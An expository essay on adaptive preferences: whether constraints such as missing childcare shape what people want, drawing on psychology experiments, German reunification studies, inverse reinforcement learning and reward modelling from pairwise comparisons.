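To distinguish a parent whose preference adapted from one who always wanted short hours, it would help to know what she wanted before the constraint began. If she said in a survey at 25 that she would most like a full-time job with good childcare, and now prefers to work part-time, we can rule out that she always wanted short hours. We cannot yet attribute the change to the lack of childcare, because she has also had a child and grown ten years older. To do so from her answers alone, we would have to assume that her wishes would have stayed the same if she had had childcare. If we also follow similar parents who had childcare, we need only assume that, with childcare, both groups' wishes would have changed by the same amount on average. This comparison gives an average effect, so the problem of bounds remains for any one parent.

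If the survey recorded only her jobs, we would have to make an assumption about her tastes or her options. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl cite work by Crawford, Griffith and Iaria that recovers preferences from people's repeated choices by assuming that their choice sets stay stable over time. A researcher who assumes that options stayed fixed will attribute every change in behaviour to tastes or prices, and one who assumes that tastes stayed fixed cannot discover that they adapted.

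Opening a nursery now and following the same parent afterwards raises another difficulty. Tian and Pearl point out that their bounds can guide action only if a person's hidden characteristics stay constant in the meantime, which they think is reasonable to assume of a patient's genes but less so in economic life. A year after the nursery opens, the parent may still prefer part-time work even though the earlier lack of childcare created that preference, or she may have changed her mind only because her child has started school.

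Researchers can also ask about options that do not exist. They could ask the parent how likely she would be to take a full-time job if a free nursery opened next door, then vary the pay, hours and distance. To rely on her answers, we would have to assume that she knows what she would do and says so honestly, but people often do not do what they say they would. Economists call this discrepancy *hypothetical bias*.

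*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use such answers without taking them at face value. In its hypothetical example, job-seekers are asked how likely they would be to accept various jobs. One says 90% for every job, while another says 90% if the pay is high and 10% otherwise. Both may be exaggerating, but they clearly care about different things. Researchers can group people with similar patterns of answers, then compare what people in the same group actually did under different conditions.

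The method works only if the same hidden traits drive both the answers and the later behaviour, and the answers are detailed enough to distinguish people who differ in those traits. Researchers can then calculate the average effect of a condition if they can link each person's answers to their later choices, but only a range for that effect if the answers and choices come from separate surveys.

Méango and colleagues applied this to health and work, using a large US survey of older people. In 2016 the survey asked some participants under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and if it was bad. In 2018 it recorded what had happened. According to people's predictions, poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates from their actual choices were smaller, and combining the choices with the predictions hardly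 changed those estimates. Méango and colleagues conclude that hypothetical bias probably mattered more here than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

In a similar study of childcare, researchers could ask people about work before they have children, then compare what those with and without a nursery want years later. The early questions are essential because, after years without childcare, a mother whose preference had adapted would give the same answers as one who had always wanted short hours. Researchers who first asked her then would group her with parents who now want the same thing, and would find that childcare had no effect on her preference even if the lack of it had changed her completely.

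## What have studies of preference change found?

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm began a line of research based on *free-choice experiments*. In these, a participant ranks a set of goods, such as art prints, chooses between two that she ranked close together, and then ranks the whole set again. On average, the chosen print moves up and the rejected print moves down, which psychologists call *spreading*. They usually explain it by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of having conflicting thoughts. Liking the rejected print conflicts with having rejected it, so she comes to like it less.

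If choosing something makes people prefer it, a parent's past jobs are both evidence and a cause of her preferences. She might have taken part-time work for lack of childcare, then come to prefer it partly because she had taken it.

### Does choosing change what people like?

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change, because a choice also reveals what someone already liked. One of their examples is an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two items they had rated equally, then between the rejected one and a third with the same rating. Only 37% took the item they had rejected, compared with 53% of children who had not made a first choice.

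The children's preferences may not have changed, because a child who gives three items the same rating probably still likes some more than others. If she picks A over B, her true order is probably ABC, ACB or CAB, and in two of those three she likes C more than B. So when the second choice is between B and C, about a third of the children should take B even if none of them has changed her mind.

Chen and Risen's proof applies the same idea to rankings. It assumes that people's preferences are fixed, that their rankings are noisy but right on average, and that they tend to choose what they prefer. Among people who first ranked print A two places above print B, those who then choose A probably always liked it more, relative to B, than those who choose B. So when they all rank the prints again, A will be further ahead among those who chose it. If the average gap is still two places, it must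 be more than two among those who chose A and less than two among those who chose B. The chosen print has then gained on the other in both groups, even though no one's preferences have changed.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is false in general. The proof relies on the average gap staying at two places. But experimenters pick these prints because they were two places apart in the first ranking, and some of that gap may have been noise. Suppose 75 of 100 people choose A and 25 choose B, and everyone's second ranking shows their true preferences.

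| True lead of the print each person chooses | A's gain among the 75 who choose A | B's gain among the 25 who choose B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four places | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| One place | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When the true lead is four places, the average gap between A and B stays at two, and the experiment shows a large change that never happened. When it is one place, the average gap shrinks to half a place and the experiment shows no change. Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that the old design is still flawed, since it can show a change in people whose preferences are fixed, but that decades of consistently positive results probably reflect a real effect.

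Chen and Risen also ran a better experiment, in which 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking and half chose after it. In the second ranking, the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one among students who had already chosen, and 1.75 places among students who had not chosen yet. The second figure can't be an effect of choosing, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. Yet Chen and Risen got a statistically significant effect when they analysed the same data in a traditional way, which excluded students who chose the lower-ranked print if they were in the first group but not if they were in the second.

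Students in that experiment made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they picked, so they may have had little reason to feel uncomfortable. In a second experiment, 100 students made the important choice knowing they would get the print they picked. The gains were 1.94 places after choosing and 0.94 before, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

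In later experiments with corrected designs, choosing still seems to change what people say they like, though by less than the old experiments suggested. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of these experiments, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that journals' reluctance to publish negative results explained it.

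The reason is less clear. In another kind of experiment, people write an essay against their own views, and dissonance theory predicts that they will move towards the essay's position if they feel they wrote it freely. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, and its main analyses did not support the prediction. In a commentary, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) caution that this result counts against one experimental method and does not refute the whole theory.

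People may also learn something while they are deciding. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, give the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally because both are tasty. When she has to choose, she can't decide by taste, so she thinks about health and takes the orange. She is still thinking about health when she rates the snacks again, and she rates the orange higher. Lee and Pezzulo cite an earlier analysis in which ratings made after a choice contained more information about that choice than ratings made before it. Noise alone would not produce this difference.

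An experiment that measures only the change in ratings can't show whether people changed them to ease discomfort about a choice or because they learned something about what they value. It would not distinguish a parent who plays down the career she gave up from one who discovered how much she valued the afternoons with her children.

Not every choice changes later preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested choices that required no weighing up. One lottery paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. Participants were randomly assigned to choose first between this lottery and either an obviously worse one or an obviously better one, so chance decided who picked it and who rejected it. The worse one might, for example, have 20p off the top prize. Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a third that was neither clearly better nor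 clearly worse. Over eight such choices for real money, people who had earlier picked the lotteries chose them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for people who had rejected them. The analysis covered 586 people, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

A parent whose only alternative to part-time work was leaving a small child alone had just as little to weigh up. Lotteries are very different from jobs, but this result gives no reason to think that merely taking the job made her like it. The result doesn't cover the effect of doing the job for years.

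### Wanting what is out of reach

Unlike the fox, who could not have had the grapes, participants in a free-choice experiment could have had the item they rejected. Six experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States, came closer to the fable (Pedersen 2020, *Greener grass or sour grapes?*). In most of them, participants took a practice round of a cognitive test and received a randomly assigned false result. Half were told they had scored in the bottom 20% and half in the top 20%, according to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* Participants then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how they would feel about a top score on the real test.

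People who thought they had done badly on the test expected less happiness from a top score than those who thought they had done well. They were also more likely to say that the test had little to do with who they were or how their lives would go. When everyone then received a top score, both groups were equally happy. The researchers call this underestimate the "sour-grape effect". The main exceptions were people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them. Two of the experiments were preregistered replications.

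These results, which Pedersen's summary links to adaptive preferences, fit the fox better than the parent who would turn down a nursery place. The participants misjudged how success would feel, but none of them refused a top score, and the mistake disappeared once they succeeded. They resemble the parent who says that offices are miserable places and then applies to work in one the week the nursery opens. The experiments show that a setback can cause such a mistake within minutes, so if an assistant asks someone how much she would enjoy a job she has failed to get, she may underestimate it.

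A failed test is also personal, whereas a structural constraint comes from outside. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, studied outcomes that people were not responsible for. They asked 288 people about the result of an election and 203 about a change in tuition fees. People judged an outcome more desirable when it seemed more likely, but only if they were strongly involved in the issue. However, these were judgments about a future event, and someone can see benefits in higher fees without preferring them to lower ones.

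### Preferences under different social conditions

The division of Germany kept people under a constraint for decades, which no laboratory could do. From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist state that redistributed income on a large scale, while West Germans lived under capitalism. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared the two populations after reunification. East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, and the difference was largest among older people, who had spent longer under communism.

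East Germans' stronger support for redistribution remained after Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for economic incentives, so it was probably not only a response to present circumstances, as when a parent may want short hours because nursery fees would use up her wages. The difference between East and West also outlasted the system that seems to have produced it. They calculated that eastern and western preferences would take one to two generations to converge. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, which extended the analysis, found that a gap remained 27 years after reunification and that convergence was slowing.

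The later study also compared people born after reunification and found signs that parents had passed on their preferences. This makes the origin of a person's preference harder to find, because the cause may lie outside their own life. For example, a woman might have had a good nursery next door since her child was born and still prefer short hours because her own mother never had one. Asking what she would want if she herself had always had childcare would not reveal this cause.

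The comparison assumes that the two populations were alike before 1945 and that people's politics had little to do with who moved. If people who disliked state control were more likely to leave the East while they could, part of the gap reflects who stayed. The comparison also doesn't identify which aspect of communism mattered. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* quotes Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln as saying that the cause could be indoctrination in schools or "simply" growing used to a large public sector. People who worry about one-sided information would object much more to indoctrination than to growing used to a large public sector.

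In *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2022) tested one such influence by itself, among about 14,000 pupils in 314 government schools in Haryana, India. Randomly chosen schools held classroom discussions about gender equality for two years, and the rest served as the comparison group that Nussbaum lacked in Andhra Pradesh. The discussions moved pupils' attitudes towards equality by 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to converting 16% of the attitudes that opposed it. The effect was still there two years after the programme ended.

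Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran measured attitudes and behaviour separately. Pupils who had taken part reported behaving more equally too, but the evidence of change was weak on two measures where their answers had real consequences. Some may have learned which answers their teachers liked, or they may have changed their minds but had few chances to act differently, since a girl who now wants a career still has to follow her parents' rules.

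Changed behaviour is equally poor evidence of changed preferences, since mothers who work longer hours once a nursery opens may have wanted those hours all along. To find out whether the nursery changed what mothers wanted, researchers would have to ask them which hours they would prefer with childcare available. Neither the German nor the Indian study asked people what they wanted for themselves in this way. Both mainly measured views about how society should work, and a parent can believe in equal careers for women and still want to work shorter hours.

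### Do people know why they chose?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report the causes of their preferences. If they are right, preferences are much harder to trace. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. When the researchers suggested it, nearly all of them denied that it had mattered.

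*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) offers a less dramatic reading. A shopper may have worked from left to right, compared each pair with the previous one, and settled on the final pair because it seemed at least as good. In that case, position mattered only because it set the order of the comparisons. She could be right that she chose the pair because it seemed finely knitted and still not know why she chose it over the others.

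The parent might similarly say, correctly, that she prefers part-time work because she loves the afternoons with her child. But she had those afternoons only because there was no nursery. People may be better at reporting their current reasons than at reporting how they came to have them, which is what someone asking about origins needs to know.

Experiments on *choice blindness* provide stronger evidence. A participant looks at photographs of two faces and picks the more attractive one. The experimenter then uses a card trick to hand her the other photograph as if she had picked it. Many participants do not notice, and explain what they liked about a face they had turned down. Johansson and colleagues (2013) then showed participants the same pairs again. Participants were now more likely to choose the faces they had first rejected, and found them more attractive even when they rated each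 face separately at the end. Chen and Risen's objection is much weaker here because participants never made the choice that seems to have changed their ratings.

One explanation, *self-perception theory*, holds that people work out what they like partly by looking at what they have done, much as they would with a stranger. Alós-Ferrer and Granic illustrate it with a shopper who can't remember whether she likes a shampoo, but remembers buying it. She concludes that she must like it and buys it again, having forgotten that she chose it the first time because she was in a hurry or it was on special offer. Similarly, a parent who has worked part-time for ten years could conclude that they prefer it, having forgotten that nursery fees were the reason they started.

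Alós-Ferrer and Granic question how far the results of such experiments generalize. The choices are usually hypothetical, they concern things like strangers' faces, and participants may have had no firm preference. A parent would certainly notice if someone congratulated her on accepting a full-time job she had turned down. She is more likely to be mistaken about something vaguer, such as how much she wanted that job at the time, or whether she stopped looking for work before or after the nursery closed.

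### From an average to one person

An average effect of 0.40 standard deviations is respectable for a psychology experiment, but it is little guide to any one participant. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a person who has made the choice will show more spreading than a person who hasn't in about 61% of such pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Chen and Risen's second experiment is similar. Estimating from each group's average and spread, and again assuming bell curves, a chosen print gaining three places on the rejected one is only about 1.3 times as common among students who had already chosen as among those who had not.

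The Indian experiment allows a more direct statement about individuals. If a pupil in a comparison school thinks that a woman's place is in the home, there is at least a 16% chance that she would not think so had her school held the discussions. This is Tian and Pearl's lower bound, (*p* − *q*)/*p*, which here is the share of such attitudes that the programme removed. The figure is an average over many attitudes, and the true chance could be much higher if the discussions also led some pupils to adopt such attitudes.

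That statement concerns the lack of a particular programme, in particular schools, at a particular age. The parent's town has its own customs, and her preference has had years to form. The studies mainly make some histories of her preference more plausible. A political system can shape preferences that outlast it by decades, and a setback can lower someone's hopes within minutes. Neither finding makes it more likely than not that the missing nursery changed what she wants. Her own account, even if sincere, may leave out the most important cause.

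## Can preference learning separate wants from constraints?

If people's accounts of their preferences can leave out the most important cause, a system might learn more by watching what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. In chess, a programmer can award 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Nobody has a similar formula for scrambling an egg, but a cook can show a robot how to do it. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced methods for working backwards from the behaviour to the reward function.

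*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this work with a branch of economics that independently developed much the same mathematics. Both fields assume that people choose whatever they expect to bring the most reward over time, but allow for some randomness because people in the same situation often act differently. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh distance, traffic, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

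A low score for a route can still reflect either a preference or a constraint. A cyclist who never rides through the park after dark may dislike the park, or may find its gates locked. If the data don't show when the gates are locked, the estimate will be the same in both cases, and it will look as if the cyclist dislikes the park.

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Some differences between them don't matter. For example, doubling every score leaves a person's ranking of the options unchanged. Researchers can resolve other differences by watching the person in enough situations. But if the person might be irrational, a much more serious ambiguity remains.

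### One behaviour, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can infer about people's goals without assuming that they pursue them rationally. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her *policy* π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

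*p*(*R*) = π.

Someone who watches the parent can learn at most her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows all of it, including what she would do if the nursery became free tomorrow. They prove that, even then, any reward function can account for any policy given a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

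Three constructed explanations can fit any policy. For example, a parent's policy might be to work part-time when a nursery costs more than £1,100 a month and full-time when it costs less.

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest score | 1 point for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants |
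| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest score | −1 point for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants to avoid |
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the scores | 0 points for everything | She has no goals and just follows a rule, like a thermostat |

All three explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so watching her for longer would not show which is right. But they would lead an assistant to treat her very differently. If it accepted the second, it would try to keep her out of every job she applied for.

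Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the three in the table, though they may seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. Any correct explanation contains enough information to work out the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself. The three in the table add only a line or two to the policy, so they are about as simple as a correct explanation can be.

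A realistic explanation needs far more detail, because it must specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can change how much people will pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both halves of the realistic explanation of the parent, she has the opposite goals and is as bad at pursuing them as she is good at pursuing her real ones. The two reversals cancel out, so her actions stay the same, and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to tell whether she wants a career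 or wants to avoid one. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is very short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

The problem could be solved with what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. They can't come from observation alone. If a man walks into a glass door, we assume that he wanted to get through it, not to hit his head. People often agree in such judgments, so they must share many of these assumptions. They don't share all of them, since intuitions about rationality vary between cultures, and people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

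Watching how someone reaches a decision can help, but this also requires assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. We could tell which by reading the procedure in her head, but only if we already knew what its parts stood for.

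The same difficulty arises if the parent leaves the nursery's letter unopened. She may not want a full-time job, or she may want one badly but have learned to expect failure. A system that assumes she is rational will favour the first explanation, while one that assumes people often stop pursuing things they still want may favour the second. Asking her is sensible, but the system would have to interpret her answer in the same way, because answering is also behaviour.

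Most methods get around the theorem by assuming that people are roughly rational. The assumption is reasonable for someone choosing a route home, but less so for someone who has stopped trying because of repeated disappointments.

### When the learner assumes the wrong options

An algorithm that learns preferences can misread even a perfectly rational person if it is wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice a cheaper, bigger one with dull packaging. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

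Such learners often assume that a person picks option *c* from choice set *C* with probability

P(*c*) = exp(*β* *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*β* *r*(*c*′)),

where *r* is her reward function, the sum covers every option *c*′ in *C*, and *β* measures how reliably she picks the best. To see how much depends on *C*, suppose that a learner considers two theories about the parent and thinks them equally likely.

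| Option | Score if she wants a career | Score if she wants short hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work with a free nursery | 2 | 1 |
| Part-time work | 1 | 2 |
| Full-time work with a £1,400 nursery | 0 | 0 |

Let *β* be 3. In reality, the nursery costs £1,400 and she takes part-time work. A parent who wanted a career would make this choice 95% of the time, and one who wanted short hours would make it nearly 100% of the time, so a learner with the right choice set is only 51% confident that she wants short hours. If the learner wrongly assumes the nursery was free, it calculates that a parent who wanted a career would have chosen part-time work only 5% of the time, and becomes 95% confident that she wants short hours.

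Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the assumed choice set differs from the real one, and by whether the best option in the two sets combined was really available to the person. They tested each class with simulated people crossing four 20-by-20 grids that contained lava. Each simulated person took the best route available to her, and the learner used that route to estimate how much she minded lava and how she valued each extra step. The learner then planned a route for her. *Regret* is how much worse this route was for her than the one the learner would have planned if it had assumed the right choice set, so negative regret means the error helped.

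| Options the learner assumed | Could the person take the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All her real options, and others she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of her real options, and others she lacked | Yes | −0.001 |
| All her real options, and others she lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Some of her real options, and others she lacked | No | 2.059 |

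Each row summarises 24 trials. The median regret was zero in every row, so many errors did not change the route. The first two averages sum to zero because swapping the real and assumed choice sets turns one error into the other.

The most harmful errors, with a regret of up to 24.7, occurred when the best option was unavailable to the person and the learner also overlooked some of the options she did have. Her choice could then be the worst of the options the learner assumed she had. In one example, both routes open to a simulated person were long and full of lava, and she took the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumed she had turned down shorter routes with less lava, and concluded she liked long routes and lava. The learner that assumes a free nursery makes the same two mistakes about the parent. It leaves out the expensive full-time option she rejected and includes a better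 one she never had.

These were toy environments with random choice sets, so the exact figures would not apply to people. Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic bias, in which the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. This small mismatch caused a regret of 0.666.

They suggest designers should err towards assuming that people have many options, since this error tends to be mild. The table supports that advice mainly for people who could take their best option. But the constraints that matter most for the origins of a preference prevent people from taking their best option, and in those cases assuming too many options did harm on average. The learner also cannot detect the mistake unless the person chooses something it had assumed was impossible.

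### Forbidden or disliked?

A system could try to learn what a person's options were instead of assuming them. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers from what people do which limits they are respecting. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The system works out the best behaviour without any constraints and compares it with what an expert did. If the expert avoided a place that the best route passes through, the system marks that place as forbidden and tries again, until its behaviour matches the expert's.

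A grid of six squares is enough to show the difficulty.

| Open | Open | Open |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | **X** | **Goal** |

Someone walks from Start to Goal, moving one square at a time but never diagonally. She earns 11 points for reaching the goal and loses half a point for each step. The direct route through square X takes two steps and earns 10 points, while the detour along the top row takes four steps and earns 9. She always takes the detour. Perhaps X is forbidden, or perhaps she is free to cross it but dislikes doing so and loses 1.5 points, which makes the direct route worth only 8.5.

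If we knew that she cared only about the steps and the goal, we could infer that X was forbidden. Methods of this kind usually take the person's goal as known, because many combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same behaviour. More recent work still does this, including *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025). The assumption is fair for a robot, because an engineer has given the robot its goal. For the parent, we would have to assume that she wants a full-time job and that an obstacle keeps her in a part-time one, but whether she wants a full-time job is what we are trying to find out.

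Changing the grid can help distinguish a forbidden square from a disliked one. Liu and colleagues use a similar example to show that the two have different effects in new surroundings. Suppose mud on the top row reduces the value of the detour from 9 points to 8. She will still take the detour if X is forbidden, but if she only dislikes X, she will now cross it for 8.5 points. If she dislikes X by 50 points, however, no ordinary amount of mud will make her cross it, and she will act as if it were forbidden. And if a fence kept her out of X until she no longer wanted to go there, removing the fence won't change her route.

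Some methods try to infer goals and constraints together. According to Liu and colleagues, this makes the ambiguity worse, and one method reaches a unique answer only by assuming that both are weighted sums of known features. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the differences between people. In its simulation, one walker prefers grass, another prefers rocks, and neither can enter water. The algorithm receives ten routes from each walker, not labeled by walker. It sorts the routes into two groups, estimates each group's preferences, and looks for squares that both groups seem to avoid.

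The algorithm correctly inferred that one walker liked grass, the other liked rocks, and water was off limits. On a five-by-five grid, its average squared error in identifying constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. However, it marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither walker had gone there. Shah and colleagues warn that, with the wrong setting, the algorithm can treat a square that people merely dislike as forbidden.

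Separating the two tastes did little to help the algorithm find the constraints. When Shah and colleagues had it assume that all the walkers shared the same tastes, the error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 when it allowed for two. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs.

Comparing people with different tastes is still a good idea. If parents with very different ambitions all avoid full-time work, they may well face a common obstacle. But suppose years without childcare have led every mother in a town to stop wanting a career. They would all avoid full-time jobs even after a free nursery opened, and the method could infer an obstacle that no longer existed. Conversely, if employers refuse full-time jobs only to mothers, fathers will keep taking those jobs, and the method will wrongly attribute the mothers' absence to their tastes.

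### What comparisons reveal

Developers of language models often ask about preferences more directly. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores how much people would like an output, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula dates from 1952 and takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If *r* is the score, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

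P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

For example, if A scores 1.1 points more than B, people should choose A about 75% of the time. This holds whether the scores are 1.1 and 0 or 101.1 and 100, because the formula uses only the difference. Comparisons can therefore identify how much better one answer is than another, but not whether either is any good.

This matters for people who are used to choosing between poor options. If the parent picks a list of part-time jobs over a list of night shifts, she may be delighted with the part-time jobs or think both lists are useless, and the comparison would look the same either way. A third answer with information about a childcare subsidy could reveal the difference, but only if someone thought to include it.

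Forced choices can also conceal indecision. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models people as having several priorities that they can't always trade off against each other. A parent torn between a career and afternoons at home might choose the part-time option half the time, and so might a parent who doesn't care which job she gets. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the two options equal scores in both cases. In the paper's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

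Some priorities concern a whole pattern of decisions. A rater might accept an answer that suggests part-time jobs to one mother, but object to an assistant that suggests them to mothers and not to fathers. Flanigan and Si show that comparing one pair of outputs at a time can distort priorities such as equal treatment, and that some such priorities don't affect the data at all. They propose asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret the comparisons. A parent could then explain that she felt torn, although she might not know what made her feel that way.

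### Who writes the prompt?

Even when people have clear preferences, a reward model may be wrong about what in an answer they like. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a causal question. The prompt and its two answers are like the treatment in a medical trial, and the rater's choice is the outcome. They give three assumptions that together are enough to work out how people would rate answers that they have not seen:

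- *Consistency*: the choice in the data is the one this rater would make if shown this prompt and these answers.
- *Unconfoundedness*: no unrecorded factor influences both which texts a rater sees and which answer she prefers.
- *Positivity*: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

The last assumption can't realistically hold for exact wording, since almost every text is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to underlying features, such as length, tone and accuracy, and also assume that these features capture everything about the text that affects the rating.

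A reward model can still confuse features that usually occur together. If every part-time job in the answers is also near home, the model can't tell whether the parent likes the part-time hours or the location. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated raters who gave instruction-following three times as much weight as truthfulness, and did not show the scores to the reward model.

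When truthfulness and instruction-following were uncorrelated in training, the reward model predicted 69.3% of new choices correctly, and 64.5% on harder pairs in which the more truthful answer was worse at following instructions. When the correlation in training was 0.9, its accuracy was 67.6% on new pairs like those in training but only 57.8% on the harder ones. The correlation is 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback collection, so this loss of accuracy is a realistic concern.

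The unconfoundedness assumption often fails because people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask about obscure topics, receive answers full of jargon, and may like jargon more than other people do. A reward model could then learn that jargon improves answers to such questions, although a patient who asked the same question might hate it. Similarly, parents without childcare may ask about part-time jobs, while parents with childcare ask about careers. Each group would rate only the answers to its own questions, so the data would contain little about how either group would rate the other's answers.

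Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this with a dataset in which some raters judged how helpful answers were and others judged how harmless they were. The two groups had written very different prompts. An earlier team had added artificial ratings to show how each group would have judged the other's material. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on different mixtures of the original and artificial ratings, and gave each model the rater's objective as an input.

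When raters in the training data had judged only their own kind of prompt, every model scored below 55% on the other kind, where guessing would score 50%. When half of the training prompts were of the other kind, the simplest model reached 60.0%, and a model with a separate scoring component for each objective reached 62.9%. Extra training discouraged this second model from using clues in the text about the rater's objective, but it raised accuracy only slightly, to 63.7%. The extra training helped more when 90% of the prompts matched the raters' objectives, raising accuracy from 56.3% to 58.9%. It didn't help when every prompt matched, because no design can make up for comparisons that are entirely missing.

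Developers usually don't know a rater's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices and showing them pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. They also note that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so weaker ones may be enough when data come from several settings.

### What caused the rater's taste?

Suppose a developer overcomes all these problems. Raters see prompts and answers at random, every combination of features appears, and the reward model predicts each rater's choices perfectly. The developer would then know that mentioning part-time hours causes the parent to rate an answer higher, but not why she likes part-time hours.

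A parent who always wanted short hours and a parent whose wish for a career faded might both choose the part-time answer 90% of the time. The reward model would give the same scores for both and correctly predict how often each chooses that answer. In the causal model of the parent's history, randomising the answers changes the options in front of her and records her choice *C*, but leaves her preference *P* as it is. To find out where *P* came from, researchers would have to learn what it would be if *E*, her earlier options, had been different, and they can't learn that by randomising answers, however many she rates.

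The developer could add each rater's history to the data. Suppose raters who lacked childcare choose the part-time answer 80% of the time, and raters who had it choose that answer 50% of the time. Knowing their histories would help predict ratings, but the gap might exist because local custom discourages both nurseries and careers. Assigning answers at random wouldn't rule out that explanation, because it only removes confounders that affect both the answers people see and the ratings they give, not those that affect both childcare and taste.

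Economic models that estimate people's preferences to predict the effects of a policy have the same limitation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers estimated what Danes wanted under the existing tax, then simulated other taxes and found that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. But a Dane who would have loved driving, and lost interest during decades of expensive cars, would count in such a model as someone who doesn't much care for cars. This may not matter much for forecasting next year's sales, but the model couldn't be used to estimate how many Danes would want a car today if cars had always been cheap.

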